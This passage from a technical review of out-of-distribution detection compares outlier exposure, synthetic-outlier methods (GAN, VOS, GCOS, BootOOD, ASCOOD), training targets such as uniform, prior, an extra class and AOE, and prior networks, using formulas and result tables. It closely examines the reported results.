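Once a collection is varied enough, its exact content seems to matter less. When Hendrycks and colleagues replaced the Wikipedia sentences with text from Project Gutenberg, a library of old books, a film-review classifier's average AUROC changed only from 89.3% to 90.1%.

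The best-known of these collections is 80 Million Tiny Images. Its creators withdrew it in 2020 after other researchers reported racist and misogynistic labels and offensive pictures in it. They asked everyone to stop using it and to delete existing copies, so anyone who complies can't repeat the original CIFAR experiments exactly.

### Outliers from image generators

A developer without a suitable collection of outliers can try to generate them. Lee and colleagues did this by training a generative adversarial network (GAN) alongside their classifier. A GAN consists of a generator that makes images and a discriminator that is trained to distinguish them from real ones. The usual GAN loss pulls the generator towards realistic ID images. Lee and colleagues added a term to the generator's loss that rewards images on which the classifier's prediction is close to uniform, which pulls the generator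 away from images that clearly belong to a class. Together, the two terms should keep the generated images near the edge of the ID data.

Hendrycks and colleagues ran Lee's code and then fine-tuned the resulting network with Outlier Exposure (OE) on real images. In their results, FPR95 is the share of in-distribution images wrongly flagged as outliers.

| ID data | Measure | Ordinary classifier | With GAN outliers | GAN, then OE |
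|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | FPR95 | 32.3 | 37.3 | 11.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | AUROC | 88.1 | 89.6 | 97.2 |
| CIFAR-100 | FPR95 | 66.6 | 66.2 | 49.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | AUROC | 67.2 | 69.3 | 77.9 |

On CIFAR-10, the GAN outliers slightly improved AUROC but worsened FPR95, while real images improved both by a wide margin. The test was less favourable to the GAN than Lee's own experiments. Hendrycks and colleagues used the default settings and a single network for all tests. They say Lee's group had tuned a new network for each test distribution, using samples from that distribution. Hendrycks's setup is the fairer test of whether the effect carries over to unseen outliers. It left out larger images and text because this type of GAN could not generate them reliably.

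Diffusion models, which produce an image by gradually removing noise, have since made generated images far more realistic. Dream-OOD, a method from 2023, changes the text representations that steer such a model so that it generates images near the boundary of a class. NCIS, a 2024 extension, replaces these simple changes with ones computed by a learned nonlinear model. Both methods need an image generator whose pretraining covered the subject, which is a problem for unusual domains, and generating the images takes a lot of computation.

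### Outliers in feature space

Generating only the feature vector that the last layer receives takes less computation than generating a whole image. Virtual outlier synthesis (VOS), a 2022 method, fits a Gaussian distribution to the features of each class and samples virtual outliers from its low-probability tails. Its loss trains a small function of the energy score to distinguish the features of real ID inputs from these outliers, rather than using a uniform target.

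VOS relies on the features having a roughly Gaussian shape. Karzanov and Detyniecki (2026), in *Geometrically Constrained Outlier Synthesis*, argue that they often don't, so that the sampled points may overlap with ID data or land in irrelevant regions. Their method (GCOS) works as follows:

1. It finds the directions in which a class's features vary most, keeps enough of them to account for about 90% of the variance, and sets those aside.
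2. It picks a direction $v$ from the remaining ones, along which real features hardly vary, and places an outlier at $\mu+\alpha v$, where $\mu$ is the class mean.
3. It chooses the distance $\alpha$ using ID examples held out for calibration. The outlier must look stranger than 95% of them but no stranger than the 99th percentile.
4. It adds a loss that separates the energy scores of the ID features from those of the outliers by a margin.

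The squared Mahalanobis distance measures how strange a point is by dividing the squared movement in each direction by the variance of the data in that direction. For a step of length $\alpha$ along a direction with variance $\lambda$, it grows as $\alpha^2/\lambda$, so a short step is enough to make a point look strange where real features barely vary.

Karzanov and Detyniecki tested the method on four tasks with outliers from the same field as the ID data. The table shows AUROC.

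| Method | Coloured digits | Dog breeds | Industrial defects | Eye diseases | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No outliers | 85.60 | 88.35 | 94.86 | 69.74 | 84.64 |
| VOS | 94.71 | 99.25 | 80.37 | 70.52 | 86.21 |
| Dream-OOD | 96.00 | 79.00 | 94.69 | 73.35 | 85.76 |
| NCIS | 96.72 | 99.35 | 96.50 | 75.29 | 91.97 |
| GCOS | 99.50 | 99.55 | 95.61 | 79.23 | 93.47 |

VOS and Dream-OOD each did much worse on one task than training without outliers, so poorly placed synthetic outliers can hurt performance. The small differences in the table deserve little weight. The FPR95 figures for these five methods are all multiples of 5% on dog breeds and of 1/65 on industrial defects, which suggests that the test groups contained very few images.

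Two of the tasks also use the term OOD loosely. A 3 in an unfamiliar colour is still a 3, and a damaged object still belongs to the same class as an undamaged one. A good score on these tasks shows that the model detects the change, but a user who wants the class might not want the model to become uncertain. The eye-disease task is closer to the intended use, because its outliers show conditions, such as glaucoma, that the classifier has no class for. Even GCOS accepted 73% of those outliers at the threshold that keeps 95% of the ID images.

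Wang, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *BootOOD*, get their virtual outliers by averaging. They use a regularity called neural collapse, which appears when training continues long after the network has stopped making errors on its training data. The features of each class gather tightly around their mean, and the class means end up at equal distances from a common centre and at equal angles to one another. BootOOD takes the features of two inputs from different classes and mixes them in proportions $t$ and $1-t$. If the class means lie at distance $m$ from the centre and there are $K$ classes, a mixture of two means lies at a distance $r$ with

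$$r^2 = m^2\left[1-2t(1-t)\,\frac{K}{K-1}\right]$$

With ten classes and an even mixture, $r$ is two-thirds of $m$. BootOOD therefore trains the network to keep these mixtures close to the centre, using an auxiliary output that sorts them into shells of different radii. A second term penalises mixtures that point towards any class. The penalty does not involve entropy, and the class outputs receive only the ordinary task loss. After training, the developer discards the auxiliary output and applies a standard detection score.

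On near-OOD tests, BootOOD had an AUROC of 92.40% for CIFAR-10, 83.09% for CIFAR-100 and 84.16% for a 200-class version of ImageNet. OE with real outliers did better than BootOOD on CIFAR-10 but worse on CIFAR-100. BootOOD's results use a different score for each dataset: the length of the feature vector for CIFAR-10, entropy for CIFAR-100 and MSP for ImageNet. The choice of score matters a great deal, because feature length gave an AUROC of only 43.09% on CIFAR-100, worse than guessing. Using MSP for every dataset would lower the CIFAR-10 figure to 89.17%. Wang, Qin and colleagues say they chose the scores using only ID validation data, but such data contain no outliers on which to measure detection.

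### Outliers made by altering images

Mixture outlier exposure (MixOE) blends whole images instead of features. It overlays an ID image on a training outlier and blends their targets in the same proportions. An image that is 70% aeroplane and 30% landscape gets a target with 70% of the probability on the aeroplane's class and the other 30% spread evenly over all classes. Confidence should then fall gradually from the ID data to the outliers, including in the region where near-OOD inputs probably lie.

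MixOE still needs an outside collection. *Image-based Outlier Synthesis With Training Data* (Regmi, CVPR 2026) makes outliers from the ID images themselves. It focuses on two cases where ordinary collections help little. In fine-grained tasks, the outliers are types of aircraft or car that differ only subtly from the known ones. In tasks with a spurious correlation, the background predicts the class. The Waterbirds dataset, for example, mostly shows waterbirds on water and landbirds on land, so a classifier may confidently report a waterbird when given a photograph of a lake with no waterbird on it. Training on unrelated photographs doesn't correct this, since few of them contain the misleading background.

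Regmi's method (ASCOOD) computes how much each pixel affects the logit of the correct class. This gives a gradient $G$, which tends to be largest on the object and smallest on the background. The method sets the small values to zero and adds a large multiple of the rest to the image:

$$x' = x+\alpha\,G$$

The change destroys the object and leaves the background mostly intact. Because it follows the gradient, it also tends to raise the logit of the original class, so the network is likely to be confident about an image that no longer shows the object. The penalty then pulls the prediction on $x'$ towards uniform. (Regmi writes the penalty as $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,u)$, but the gradient he derives from it, $p_k-1/K$, is that of the cross-entropy to uniform.) ASCOOD also rescales every feature vector to the same length to limit overconfidence.

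For the comparison, OE and MixOE used photographs of cars as outliers in the two tasks with spurious correlations, Waterbirds and CelebA (a collection of portraits). They used photographs of scenes in the fine-grained tasks. The table shows AUROC.

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | Aircraft | Cars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier (MSP) | 77.2 | 82.5 | 80.5 | 87.1 |
| OE | 92.6 | 70.2 | 82.9 | 85.6 |
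| MixOE | 88.1 | 74.3 | 83.5 | 90.2 |
| ASCOOD | 97.5 | 86.5 | 89.8 | 91.9 |

On Waterbirds, FPR95 was 11.4% for ASCOOD, 33.3% for OE and 42.1% for MixOE. OE with poorly matched outliers did worse than an ordinary classifier on CelebA and cars. MixOE came close to ASCOOD on cars but did not consistently outperform OE.

The rescaled features account for part of ASCOOD's advantage. Without them, its AUROC was still well above OE's, at 88.7% on aircraft and 90.2% on cars, so the outliers probably contribute most of the gain on those two tasks. OE might also have done better with a larger and more varied collection than a single set of scenes.

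### Searching for the worst case

Wang and colleagues, whose bound in the previous section depends on the distance between training outliers and real ones, also proposed a way to reduce that dependence. Their method, distributional-augmented learning (DAL), trains against every outlier distribution within a chosen Wasserstein distance $\rho$ of the collected one:

$$\min_\theta\Big[R_{\text{in}}(\theta)+w\max_{D':\,W(D',D_{\text{out}})\le\rho}R_{D'}(\theta)\Big]$$

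If the real outliers lie within that distance, the penalty on them is at most the maximum, so making the maximum small guarantees a small penalty on them. If they lie further away, the set still contains a distribution closer to them than the collected one, by up to $\rho$.

Searching all these distributions directly is impossible, but a theorem from optimal transport replaces that search with a separate one for each outlier, with a penalty of $\gamma$ per unit of distance the example moves. DAL adds a small random change to an outlier's feature vector, then adjusts the change over several steps to increase the OE loss minus $\gamma$ times the size of the change. If the average change exceeds $\rho$, DAL raises $\gamma$, and otherwise lowers it. The network then trains on the altered features. Wang and colleagues report that this reduced the average FPR95 by 1.99 to 13.46 percentage points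 compared with OE on the CIFAR benchmarks.

If $\rho$ is at least the distance between the collected outliers and the ID data, the set includes the ID distribution. The penalty can then push the model toward uniform predictions on the inputs it is supposed to classify.

### How hard should the outliers be?

An outlier's difficulty matters because the gradient of the cross-entropy to uniform approaches zero as the model's prediction approaches uniform. Predictions on easy outliers soon become nearly uniform, so further training on them barely changes the model, while hard outliers, on which the model is still confident, continue to change it.

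Regmi tested this by subtracting the gradient from the image instead of adding it. Both changes destroy the object, but subtraction lowers the logit of the original class, which makes the outlier easier to tell apart from ID images. With subtraction, AUROC fell from 91.9% to 86.3% on cars and from 89.8% to 83.6% on aircraft. Shuffling the object's pixels worked about as badly. Hendrycks and colleagues also found that text outliers worked significantly better after being processed to look more like the ID text, since a network may otherwise learn to separate the two by some trivial cue.

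Easy outliers are still useful alongside hard ones. When Hendrycks and colleagues gave difficult outliers more weight in the loss, detection improved on the hardest test sets but became slightly worse on inputs such as noise. Training mostly on near misses leaves fewer examples that don't resemble any class. This is another reason to prefer a varied collection with outliers at many levels of difficulty.

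Outliers can also be too close to the ID data. If an outlier looks just like an ID example, the network gets two conflicting targets for the same input. GCOS uses the 95th and 99th percentiles to try to avoid this, but Karzanov and Detyniecki chose them as conventional significance levels, and the best range may differ between tasks.

### When ID examples get into the outlier set

Large collections from the web usually contain some examples of the known classes. Hendrycks and colleagues removed all CIFAR images from 80 Million Tiny Images, but this does not remove other photographs of cats or trucks.

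The formula for the ideal prediction in the previous section gives an idea of the damage. Suppose a share $\varepsilon$ of the training outliers really comes from the ID distribution and the rest look nothing like it. At an ID input, the outlier density is then $\varepsilon$ times the ID density, and the weight on the ordinary classifier's prediction becomes

$$s = \frac{1}{1+w\varepsilon}$$

With ten classes, a penalty weight of 0.5 and 10% contamination, a confidence that should be 95% falls to 91%. The weight $s$ is the same for every ID input and zero for the genuine outliers, so outlier detection should get only slightly worse.

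Contamination is worse when it is concentrated in one class. If the ten classes are equally common and all the stray images are trucks, the outlier density at a truck is ten times higher than if the stray images were spread evenly across the classes. Confidence on trucks then falls from 95% to 67%, while confidence on the other nine classes stays at 95%. A detector would start to flag ordinary trucks. If trucks make up only 0.1% of the outliers, as they might in a varied collection, confidence on them falls only to 94.6%. These values are for an ideal model with unlimited data, and a real network could do better or worse.

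The problem is most severe with the unlabelled inputs that a deployed model receives. These would otherwise be the most relevant data because they contain the outliers that users actually send, but they also contain far more ID inputs. If 90% of them are ID and a developer treats them all as outliers, then by the same calculation the model's confidence falls from 95% to 69% on every class.

WOODS, the method of *Training OOD Detectors in their Natural Habitats* (2022), avoids this by replacing the penalty with a constrained problem. It trains a classifier and a detector together to accept as few of the unlabelled inputs as possible, subject to two conditions:

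- The detector may flag at most a share $\alpha$ of the labelled ID examples.
- The classifier's task loss must stay below a limit $\tau$.

Suppose there are 1,000 unlabelled inputs, of which 900 are ID, and $\alpha$ is 5%. The unlabelled ID inputs come from the same distribution as the labelled ones, so the detector can flag only about 45 of them without breaking the first condition. It can reduce the number of accepted inputs further only by flagging the 100 outliers, which the developer never has to identify.

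The argument depends on the two groups of ID inputs having the same distribution. If users' photographs are darker than the labelled ones, for example, the detector can flag them for being dark and still meet the condition. *Beyond Toy Benchmarks* reports in its plant-disease evaluation that the proportion of outliers in the mixture also affects how well the method works.

The usual experiments with WOODS are also easier than those with OE in that they test a detector on the same kind of outlier it was trained on, whereas OE experiments test it on kinds it has never seen. *How Does Unlabeled Data Provably Help Out-of-Distribution Detection?* (2024) follows the original set-up, which uses half of the CIFAR training images as labelled data and mixes the other half with enough outliers to make up 10% of the mixture. If those outliers are photographs of house numbers, so are the test outliers.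 The results therefore show how well a detector learns to recognize a kind of outlier that has already appeared in deployment.

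## Should the target be uniform, the class prior or something else?

Besides the outliers themselves, the penalty needs a target, which is the prediction the model should make on them. With a target $q$ and unlimited data, the ideal prediction is the mixture derived earlier:

$$f_y(x) = s(x)\,P(y\mid x) + (1-s(x))\,q_y$$

The target determines where the share $1-s(x)$ goes. A uniform target spreads it evenly over the classes. The class prior splits it according to how often each class appears in the training data, so most of it goes to the common classes. A developer can also add an output for "none of these" and assign the whole share to it.

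### Worst-case loss and expected loss

Some unfamiliar inputs do have a correct label. A classifier that sorts film reviews into favourable and unfavourable might receive a restaurant review, which is also one or the other. If the label is $y$, the log loss is $-\log p_y$, and its worst case over all labels is

$$\max_y\,(-\log p_y) = -\log\big(\min_y p_y\big) \;\ge\; \log K$$

The inequality holds because the smallest of $K$ probabilities that sum to one cannot exceed $1/K$. Only the uniform distribution reaches the bound, so it is the safest prediction for someone who knows nothing about the labels.

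If the labels of unfamiliar inputs follow the class prior $\pi$, the expected loss is

$$-\sum_y \pi_y\log p_y = H(\pi)+\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,p)$$

This is smallest when $p=\pi$, and the minimum $H(\pi)$ is at most $\log K$. With two classes that make up 90% and 10% of the data, the losses are:

| Prediction | Label is the common class | Label is the rare class | Expected, if labels follow the prior |
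|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform (0.5, 0.5) | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| Prior (0.9, 0.1) | 0.105 | 2.303 | 0.325 |

Compared with predicting uniform, predicting the prior halves the expected loss but more than triples the worst-case loss. The uniform prediction has the lower expected loss once the rare class makes up more than about 27% of the unfamiliar inputs. If the rare class is a disease and the unfamiliar scans come from a hospital with sicker patients, the uniform prediction could easily be better.

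Neither argument applies to an input that belongs to no class, because it has no label on which to compute a loss. The target for such an input should be a prediction that the user can recognize as a warning.

### Why the prior breaks MSP

Suppose training makes the model predict exactly the class prior for an outlier in the 90/10 example. The outlier's MSP is then 0.9. A familiar input that could equally well belong to either class has an MSP of 0.5, so a detector based on MSP gives it a higher outlier score than the actual outlier. To catch the outlier, the user has to flag every input with an MSP of 0.9 or less.

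The score therefore has to measure distance from the prior, for example with $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,\pi)$. A small distance then indicates an outlier.

| Prediction | KL from uniform | KL from the prior |
|---|---|---|
| Confident in the common class (0.99, 0.01) | 0.637 | 0.071 |
| Confident in the rare class (0.01, 0.99) | 0.637 | 2.225 |
| Undecided (0.5, 0.5) | 0 | 0.511 |
| Equal to the prior (0.9, 0.1) | 0.368 | 0 |

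The new score separates undecided inputs from outliers, but it gives outliers and confident predictions of the common class very similar values. Those predictions cover most of the familiar data, so small errors in the model's probabilities could cause many false alarms.

The prior can also change which class the model picks. A uniform target adds the same amount to every class's probability, so the most likely class stays the same. If an ordinary classifier would give the rare class 95% probability, using the prior as the target changes that to $0.95\,s+0.1\,(1-s)$, which is below one half whenever $s$ is below 0.47. The model then assigns the input to the common class, although the evidence among the known classes still strongly favours the rare one.

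### Class imbalance in practice

Hendrycks and colleagues suggest the class prior as a possible target for imbalanced data, but say that the uniform target worked well enough on their datasets. Their CIFAR experiments can't show which target is better, because the CIFAR classes are equally common and so the two targets are identical.

Later work found that class imbalance does cause problems. In *Detecting Out-of-distribution Data through In-distribution Class Prior*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2023) examined OOD detection scores for models that are already trained. Some of these scores assume that an OOD input is equally likely to belong to each known class. They argue that in several common situations these probabilities should follow the class prior instead, and they propose two ways to correct existing scores. They report that both corrections improved detection for models trained on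 imbalanced data. These results support measuring predictions against the prior, but they don't test the prior as a training target.

No choice of target removes a more basic problem, which is that detectors can mistake inputs from rare classes for OOD inputs. Liu, Fu and colleagues (2024) found this in different detectors in *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection on Imbalanced Data Distribution*. The mixture formula gives one reason to expect it after training with outliers. Suppose the penalty weight is 0.5 and ID data are nine times as dense as outliers around a typical member of a common class. Then $s$ is 0.95 there. Around an equally typical member of a class that is 100 times rarer, ID data are only 0.09 times as dense as outliers, and $s$ is 0.15.

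With ten classes and a uniform target, the model's confidence in the rare class falls to 23% when it should be 95%, and a detector would probably flag the input by mistake. If the target is the class prior and the most common class makes up 40% of the data, the model gives that class about 34% and the correct class about 15%, so it predicts the wrong class.

Resampling can avoid much of this. In the plant-disease evaluation in *Beyond Toy Benchmarks*, each class makes up between 8% and 31% of the images, but training draws images from rare classes more often. The classes therefore appear about equally often during training, so the training prior is close to uniform.

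Choi, Jeong and Choi (2023), in *Balanced Energy Regularization Loss for Out-of-distribution Detection*, use a different prior for a different purpose. They run a trained classifier on the outliers and count how often it assigns them to each class. The resulting shares $\pi^{\text{out}}$ describe which classes the outliers are mistaken for, whereas the ordinary class prior describes the ID data. Each outlier then gets a number

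$$Z(x) = \sum_j p_j(x)\,\pi_j^{\text{out}}$$

which is large when the model assigns the outlier to a class that attracts many of them. Choi and colleagues use it in the outlier part of the energy loss, both as a weight and to raise the margin:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x'\sim D_{\text{out}}}\Big[Z(x')\,\max\big(0,\;m_{\text{out}}+\alpha Z(x')-E(x')\big)^2\Big]$$

The paper's printed formula has the opposite sign inside the maximum, which would penalise outliers for having high energy. If the model assigns 90% of outliers to one of two classes, an outlier it confidently assigns to that class gets nine times the weight of one it assigns to the other, and also has a higher target energy.

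An exponent $\gamma$ on the shares controls how strongly classes differ, and when it is zero, $Z$ is $1/K$ for every outlier. Choi and colleagues set it to 3 for labelling the pixels of street scenes and to 0.75 for long-tailed CIFAR data, in which the most common class has 100 times as many images as the rarest. On the long-tailed data, they report better detection than with OE, the ordinary energy loss or PASCL, a 2022 method that adapts contrastive learning (training that groups features by class) to such data.

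They also report improvements on the balanced datasets, but the class shares can't explain much of the gain there. For ordinary CIFAR-100, $\gamma$ is only 0.025 and $\alpha$ is 100. $Z$ is then close to 0.01 for every outlier, so the new loss is almost the old one with the margin raised by one and the outlier term divided by 100.

### A class for "none of these"

An extra class avoids the choice between uniform and prior. The developer labels every training outlier as class $K+1$ and trains with ordinary cross-entropy. With unlimited data, the outputs are

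$$f_y(x)=s(x)\,P(y\mid x)\ \text{ for the known classes},\qquad f_{K+1}(x)=1-s(x)$$

The extra output distinguishes an ambiguous familiar input from an outlier. The ambiguous input's probability is divided among the known classes, and its extra output stays near zero. The ratios between the known classes are the same as in an ordinary classifier, so a user who drops the extra output and rescales the rest loses the warning.

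Researchers disagreed about how well an extra reject class works. Hendrycks and colleagues found that OE improved classifiers with a reject class but left them less competitive than ordinary ones, though they gave no figures for the reject-class models. Dhamija and colleagues objected that an extra class forces all unknown inputs into one region of feature space, even though those inputs may have nothing in common. Thulasidasan, Thapa and colleagues (2021), in *An Effective Baseline for Robustness to Distributional Shift*, acknowledged a similar concern, that the extra output might only capture inputs aligned with its weights, and answered it with experiments.

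They trained image classifiers with 100,000 outliers from 80 Million Tiny Images and used the probability of the extra class as the score. With CIFAR-10 as the ID data, its AUROC was above 99.4% on all four test sets in the comparison with OE, which had between 96.2% and 99.6%. Harder tasks gave more varied results. These are some of the AUROC figures:

| ID data | OOD data | OE | Extra class |
|---|---|---|---|
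| CIFAR-100 | House numbers | 86.9 | 85.4 |
| CIFAR-100 | Scenes (LSUN) | 83.4 | 97.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | Places | 86.5 | 94.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | Random noise | 95.7 | 90.0 |
| Film reviews | Other film reviews | 85.9 | 99.4 |
| Film reviews | Restaurant reviews | 92.7 | 99.7 |
| Film reviews | Image descriptions | 88.3 | 70.7 |
| Film reviews | Text from a translation dataset | 92.9 | 90.6 |

The extra class was far better at detecting scenes and far worse at detecting image descriptions. Its results on CIFAR-100 also varied a lot between runs, with a standard deviation of 11.8 points on noise and 6.3 on house numbers. A high score isn't always what a user wants, because a classifier with an extra class would reject "other film reviews" even though they have good answers.

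Several differences between the experiments could explain the disagreement. Hendrycks and colleagues added OE to finished classifiers and fine-tuned them briefly. If they added the reject class the same way, the network had to learn a new output in that short time, whereas a uniform target only adjusts existing outputs. *Beyond Toy Benchmarks* reports that adding a class to a trained model disrupted its features, so training started again from general-purpose weights. Thulasidasan and colleagues compared their image classifiers with OE's published figures instead of retraining OE. Those figures may understate OE's performance, since Hendrycks and colleagues say it can do better when training starts from scratch.

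The choice of test sets also affects the comparison. The extra class estimates only $s(x)$, and Bitterwolf and colleagues found that such scores were worse than OE at distinguishing CIFAR-100 images from CIFAR-10 images. Thulasidasan's image comparison with OE didn't include that pair.

*Beyond Toy Benchmarks* compares an extra class with OE, using the same 1,600 training outliers for both. The classifier with the extra class had an AUROC of at least 99.9% on cars, textures and flowers, and OE had between 82.6% and 93.3%. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the extra class, because that classifier also used a separate yes-or-no output for each class instead of softmax, and started from different weights. Separate outputs alone, without any outliers, raised AUROC on flowers from 41.5% to 79.4%.

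*AOE* (Wan, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives a more closely matched comparison of OE and OCL, a 2024 method built around an extra outlier class, using the same benchmark and type of network for both. On near-OOD inputs, the two were within 0.7 points of AUROC on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a 200-class version of ImageNet. On far-OOD inputs, OCL was ahead by 0.7, 2.3 and 1.6 points, respectively. OCL has other components besides the extra class, but these results suggest that the choice between OE and an extra class matters much less than the original experiments for either approach implied.

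### Using the model's own softened prediction

The main proposal in *AOE* is a target that differs for every outlier. A school bus looks more like a truck than like a cat, and Wan and colleagues argue that a uniform label discards this information. They call the result over-softening. Their method, Adaptive Confidence OE (AOE), takes the model's own logits $z$ on an outlier and divides them by a temperature $T$ before applying softmax, which flattens the distribution while keeping the classes in the same order:

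$$q_T = \mathrm{softmax}(z/T),\qquad T>1$$

In the version that usually did better, training adjusts the network and the temperature together:

$$\min_{\theta,\,T}\;\mathbb{E}_{\text{in}}\big[-\log p_y\big]+\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{out}}\big[d(q_T,\,u)+d(p,\,q_T)\big]$$

Here $d$ is a distance such as KL divergence. The first distance flattens the target, and the second moves the prediction towards it. Another version alternates between updating the temperature $T$ and updating the network. In both versions, $T$ must stay between 1 and 10, and the finished model doesn't use $T$.

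Suppose the logits for a school bus are 4 for truck, 2 for car and 0 for cat.

| | Truck | Car | Cat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction $p$ | 0.867 | 0.117 | 0.016 |
| Softened target, $T=2$ | 0.665 | 0.245 | 0.090 |
| Gradient, softened target | 0.202 | −0.127 | −0.074 |
| Gradient, uniform target | 0.534 | −0.216 | −0.317 |

Both gradients come from the KL divergence from the target to the prediction, with the target held fixed. The uniform target pushes the truck logit down more than twice as hard as the softened target does. It also raises the cat logit more than the car logit, while the softened target does the opposite.

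However, the target changes with the model. At any temperature above one, $q_T$ equals $p$ only if all the logits are equal, and the two outlier terms are both zero only for a uniform prediction. AOE therefore has the same ideal prediction on a pure outlier as OE. It moves the model toward that prediction more gently, and the model's predictions keep similarities between classes only to the extent that training falls short of uniform.

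Wan and colleagues also argue theoretically that uniform labels limit the gap in MSP between ID inputs and outliers. Their argument rests on an upper bound, which can't show that the gap is small. MSP can never be lower than $1/K$, the value a uniform prediction gives, so for a given confidence on ID inputs, no other target can produce a larger gap on the training outliers. Any advantage of AOE must therefore come from its effect on new outliers or on ID inputs.

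In the experiments, the joint version of AOE reduced FPR95 (here the share of OOD inputs wrongly accepted) on near-OOD and far-OOD inputs by 2.4 and 2.5 points respectively for CIFAR-10, 0.6 and 8.7 points for CIFAR-100, and 1.7 and 2.1 points for ImageNet. The abstract gives slightly larger figures for some of these because it reports the better version of AOE for each setting. Classification accuracy hardly changed on CIFAR and rose by 0.7 points on ImageNet.

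Most of the large gain on CIFAR-100 comes from a single test set. FPR95 fell from 51.8% to 24.7% on house numbers, but by less than four points on each of handwritten digits, textures and places. The gain was also smaller with a wider architecture, where the far-OOD reduction was only 1.3 points.

Wan and colleagues then replaced the softened predictions with other targets. Random hard labels assign each outlier to one arbitrary class, and random soft labels spread the probability arbitrarily over the classes. The table shows AUROC.

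| Target for outliers | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | CIFAR-100, near | CIFAR-100, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform (OE) | 94.82 | 96.00 | 88.30 | 81.41 |
| Random hard label | 94.76 | 95.44 | 88.49 | 83.60 |
| Random soft label | 95.01 | 95.38 | 88.36 | 84.11 |
| Softened prediction, $T$ fixed at 4.5 | 95.07 | 96.61 | 87.49 | 85.48 |
| AOE, joint training | 95.64 | 97.04 | 88.32 | 86.04 |

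Random labels did about as well as uniform ones, although calling a school bus a frog sounds like a much worse instruction than calling it nothing in particular. The gradients explain why. If training assigns an outlier to a random class $Y$, the gradient of the cross-entropy on logit $k$ is $p_k-\mathbf{1}[Y=k]$, where the last term is 1 if $Y=k$ and 0 otherwise. Each class comes up with probability $1/K$, so the average gradient is

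$$\mathbb{E}_Y\big[p_k-\mathbf{1}[Y=k]\big] = p_k-\frac{1}{K}$$

This is exactly the gradient of the uniform-target loss. Random soft labels give the same gradient on average if their mean is uniform. They add noise to each step, but the noise cancels out over many steps if the labels are redrawn or the network can't memorise which outlier got which label.

On far-OOD inputs for CIFAR-100, random labels were 2.2 to 2.7 points better than uniform ones, about half of AOE's 4.6-point gain. Part of the difference may be chance, since the standard deviations for OE and the random labels are between 1.3 and 2.2 points. But random labels contain no information about which class an outlier resembles, so preserved similarity can't explain the gain they produced. That explanation has more support on CIFAR-10, where random labels didn't reproduce AOE's improvement.

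## What do prior networks add?

Prior networks, like an extra class, are a way to separate outliers from familiar inputs that are merely ambiguous. An even spread of probability can mean either that the known classes overlap or that the input is unfamiliar, as in the euro coin example. Malinin and Gales (2018), in *Predictive Uncertainty Estimation via Prior Networks*, argued that the two cases call for different responses. If a scrawled digit could be a 3 or an 8, more training data won't settle which it is (data uncertainty). If an input is of a kind the model wasn't trained on (knowledge uncertainty, which they called distributional uncertainty), a developer can collect and label examples of that kind.

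An ensemble, a group of separately trained networks, can in principle tell an ambiguous input from an unfamiliar one. If a scrawled digit could be a 3 or an 8, every member should split its probability between those two classes. On an unfamiliar input, each member may be confident about a different class. The average prediction is spread out in both cases, but the members disagree only in the second. However, ensembles take more computation than a single network, and their members aren't guaranteed to disagree on unfamiliar inputs. Malinin and Gales instead trained a single network to output the amount of disagreement directly.

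### The Dirichlet distribution and its precision

A prior network's output describes a distribution over class-probability vectors $\mu=(\mu_1,\dots,\mu_K)$. The usual choice is the Dirichlet distribution, which has one positive number per class, the concentrations $\alpha_1,\dots,\alpha_K$:

$$\mathrm{Dir}(\mu\mid\alpha)=\frac{\Gamma(\alpha_0)}{\prod_k\Gamma(\alpha_k)}\prod_k\mu_k^{\alpha_k-1},\qquad \alpha_0=\sum_k\alpha_k$$

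The gamma function $\Gamma$ extends the factorial to non-integers and is used here only to make the density integrate to one. The sum $\alpha_0$ is called the precision, which is unrelated to the precision in AUPR. A higher $\alpha_0$ concentrates the distribution more tightly around its mean. When every concentration is one, the Dirichlet is flat, meaning that all probability vectors are equally likely.

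A Dirichlet's concentrations behave like counts. *Prior and Posterior Networks*, a survey of these methods by Ulmer, Hardmeier and Frellsen (2021), gives the rule from Bayesian statistics that $N_k$ observations of class $k$ increase $\alpha_k$ by $N_k$. For example, 100 observations of the first class change a flat Dirichlet over three classes from (1, 1, 1) to (101, 1, 1).

The mean of a Dirichlet, $\alpha_k/\alpha_0$, gives the ordinary prediction. If the network sets $\alpha_k=e^{z_k}$, this mean is the softmax of the logits, so any softmax classifier can be read as outputting a Dirichlet. However, ordinary training leaves the precision, $\alpha_0$, undetermined, because adding 5 to every logit multiplies every concentration by about 148 without changing the prediction or the cross-entropy. The free energy used by the energy loss is $-\log\alpha_0$, so both methods use the precision that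 ordinary training leaves undetermined.

### Separating the two kinds of uncertainty

The entropy of the mean prediction measures total uncertainty. The expected entropy of a vector drawn from the Dirichlet measures data uncertainty, because it is high only if the individual vectors are themselves spread out. The difference between them is the mutual information between the label and the probability vector, and it measures knowledge uncertainty:

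$$I = H\big(\mathbb{E}[\mu]\big)-\mathbb{E}\big[H(\mu)\big] = -\sum_k\frac{\alpha_k}{\alpha_0}\Big(\log\frac{\alpha_k}{\alpha_0}-\psi(\alpha_k+1)+\psi(\alpha_0+1)\Big)$$

Here $\psi$ is the digamma function, the derivative of $\log\Gamma$. For whole numbers $m<n$, the difference $\psi(n+1)-\psi(m+1)$ reduces to the sum $\frac{1}{m+1}+\dots+\frac{1}{n}$.

For (1, 1, 1), the expected entropy is $\psi(4)-\psi(2)=\frac12+\frac13=0.8333$. The mean prediction is one third per class, which has entropy $\log 3=1.0986$, so the mutual information is 0.2653 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). For (100, 100, 100), the mean prediction is the same, but the expected entropy is $\frac{1}{101}+\dots+\frac{1}{300}=1.0953$ and the mutual information is only 0.0033.

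| Concentrations | Prediction | Total uncertainty | Data uncertainty | Knowledge uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 0.333, 0.333, 0.333 | 1.099 | 0.833 | 0.265 |
| 100, 100, 100 | 0.333, 0.333, 0.333 | 1.099 | 1.095 | 0.003 |
| 101, 1, 1 | 0.981, 0.010, 0.010 | 0.109 | 0.101 | 0.008 |

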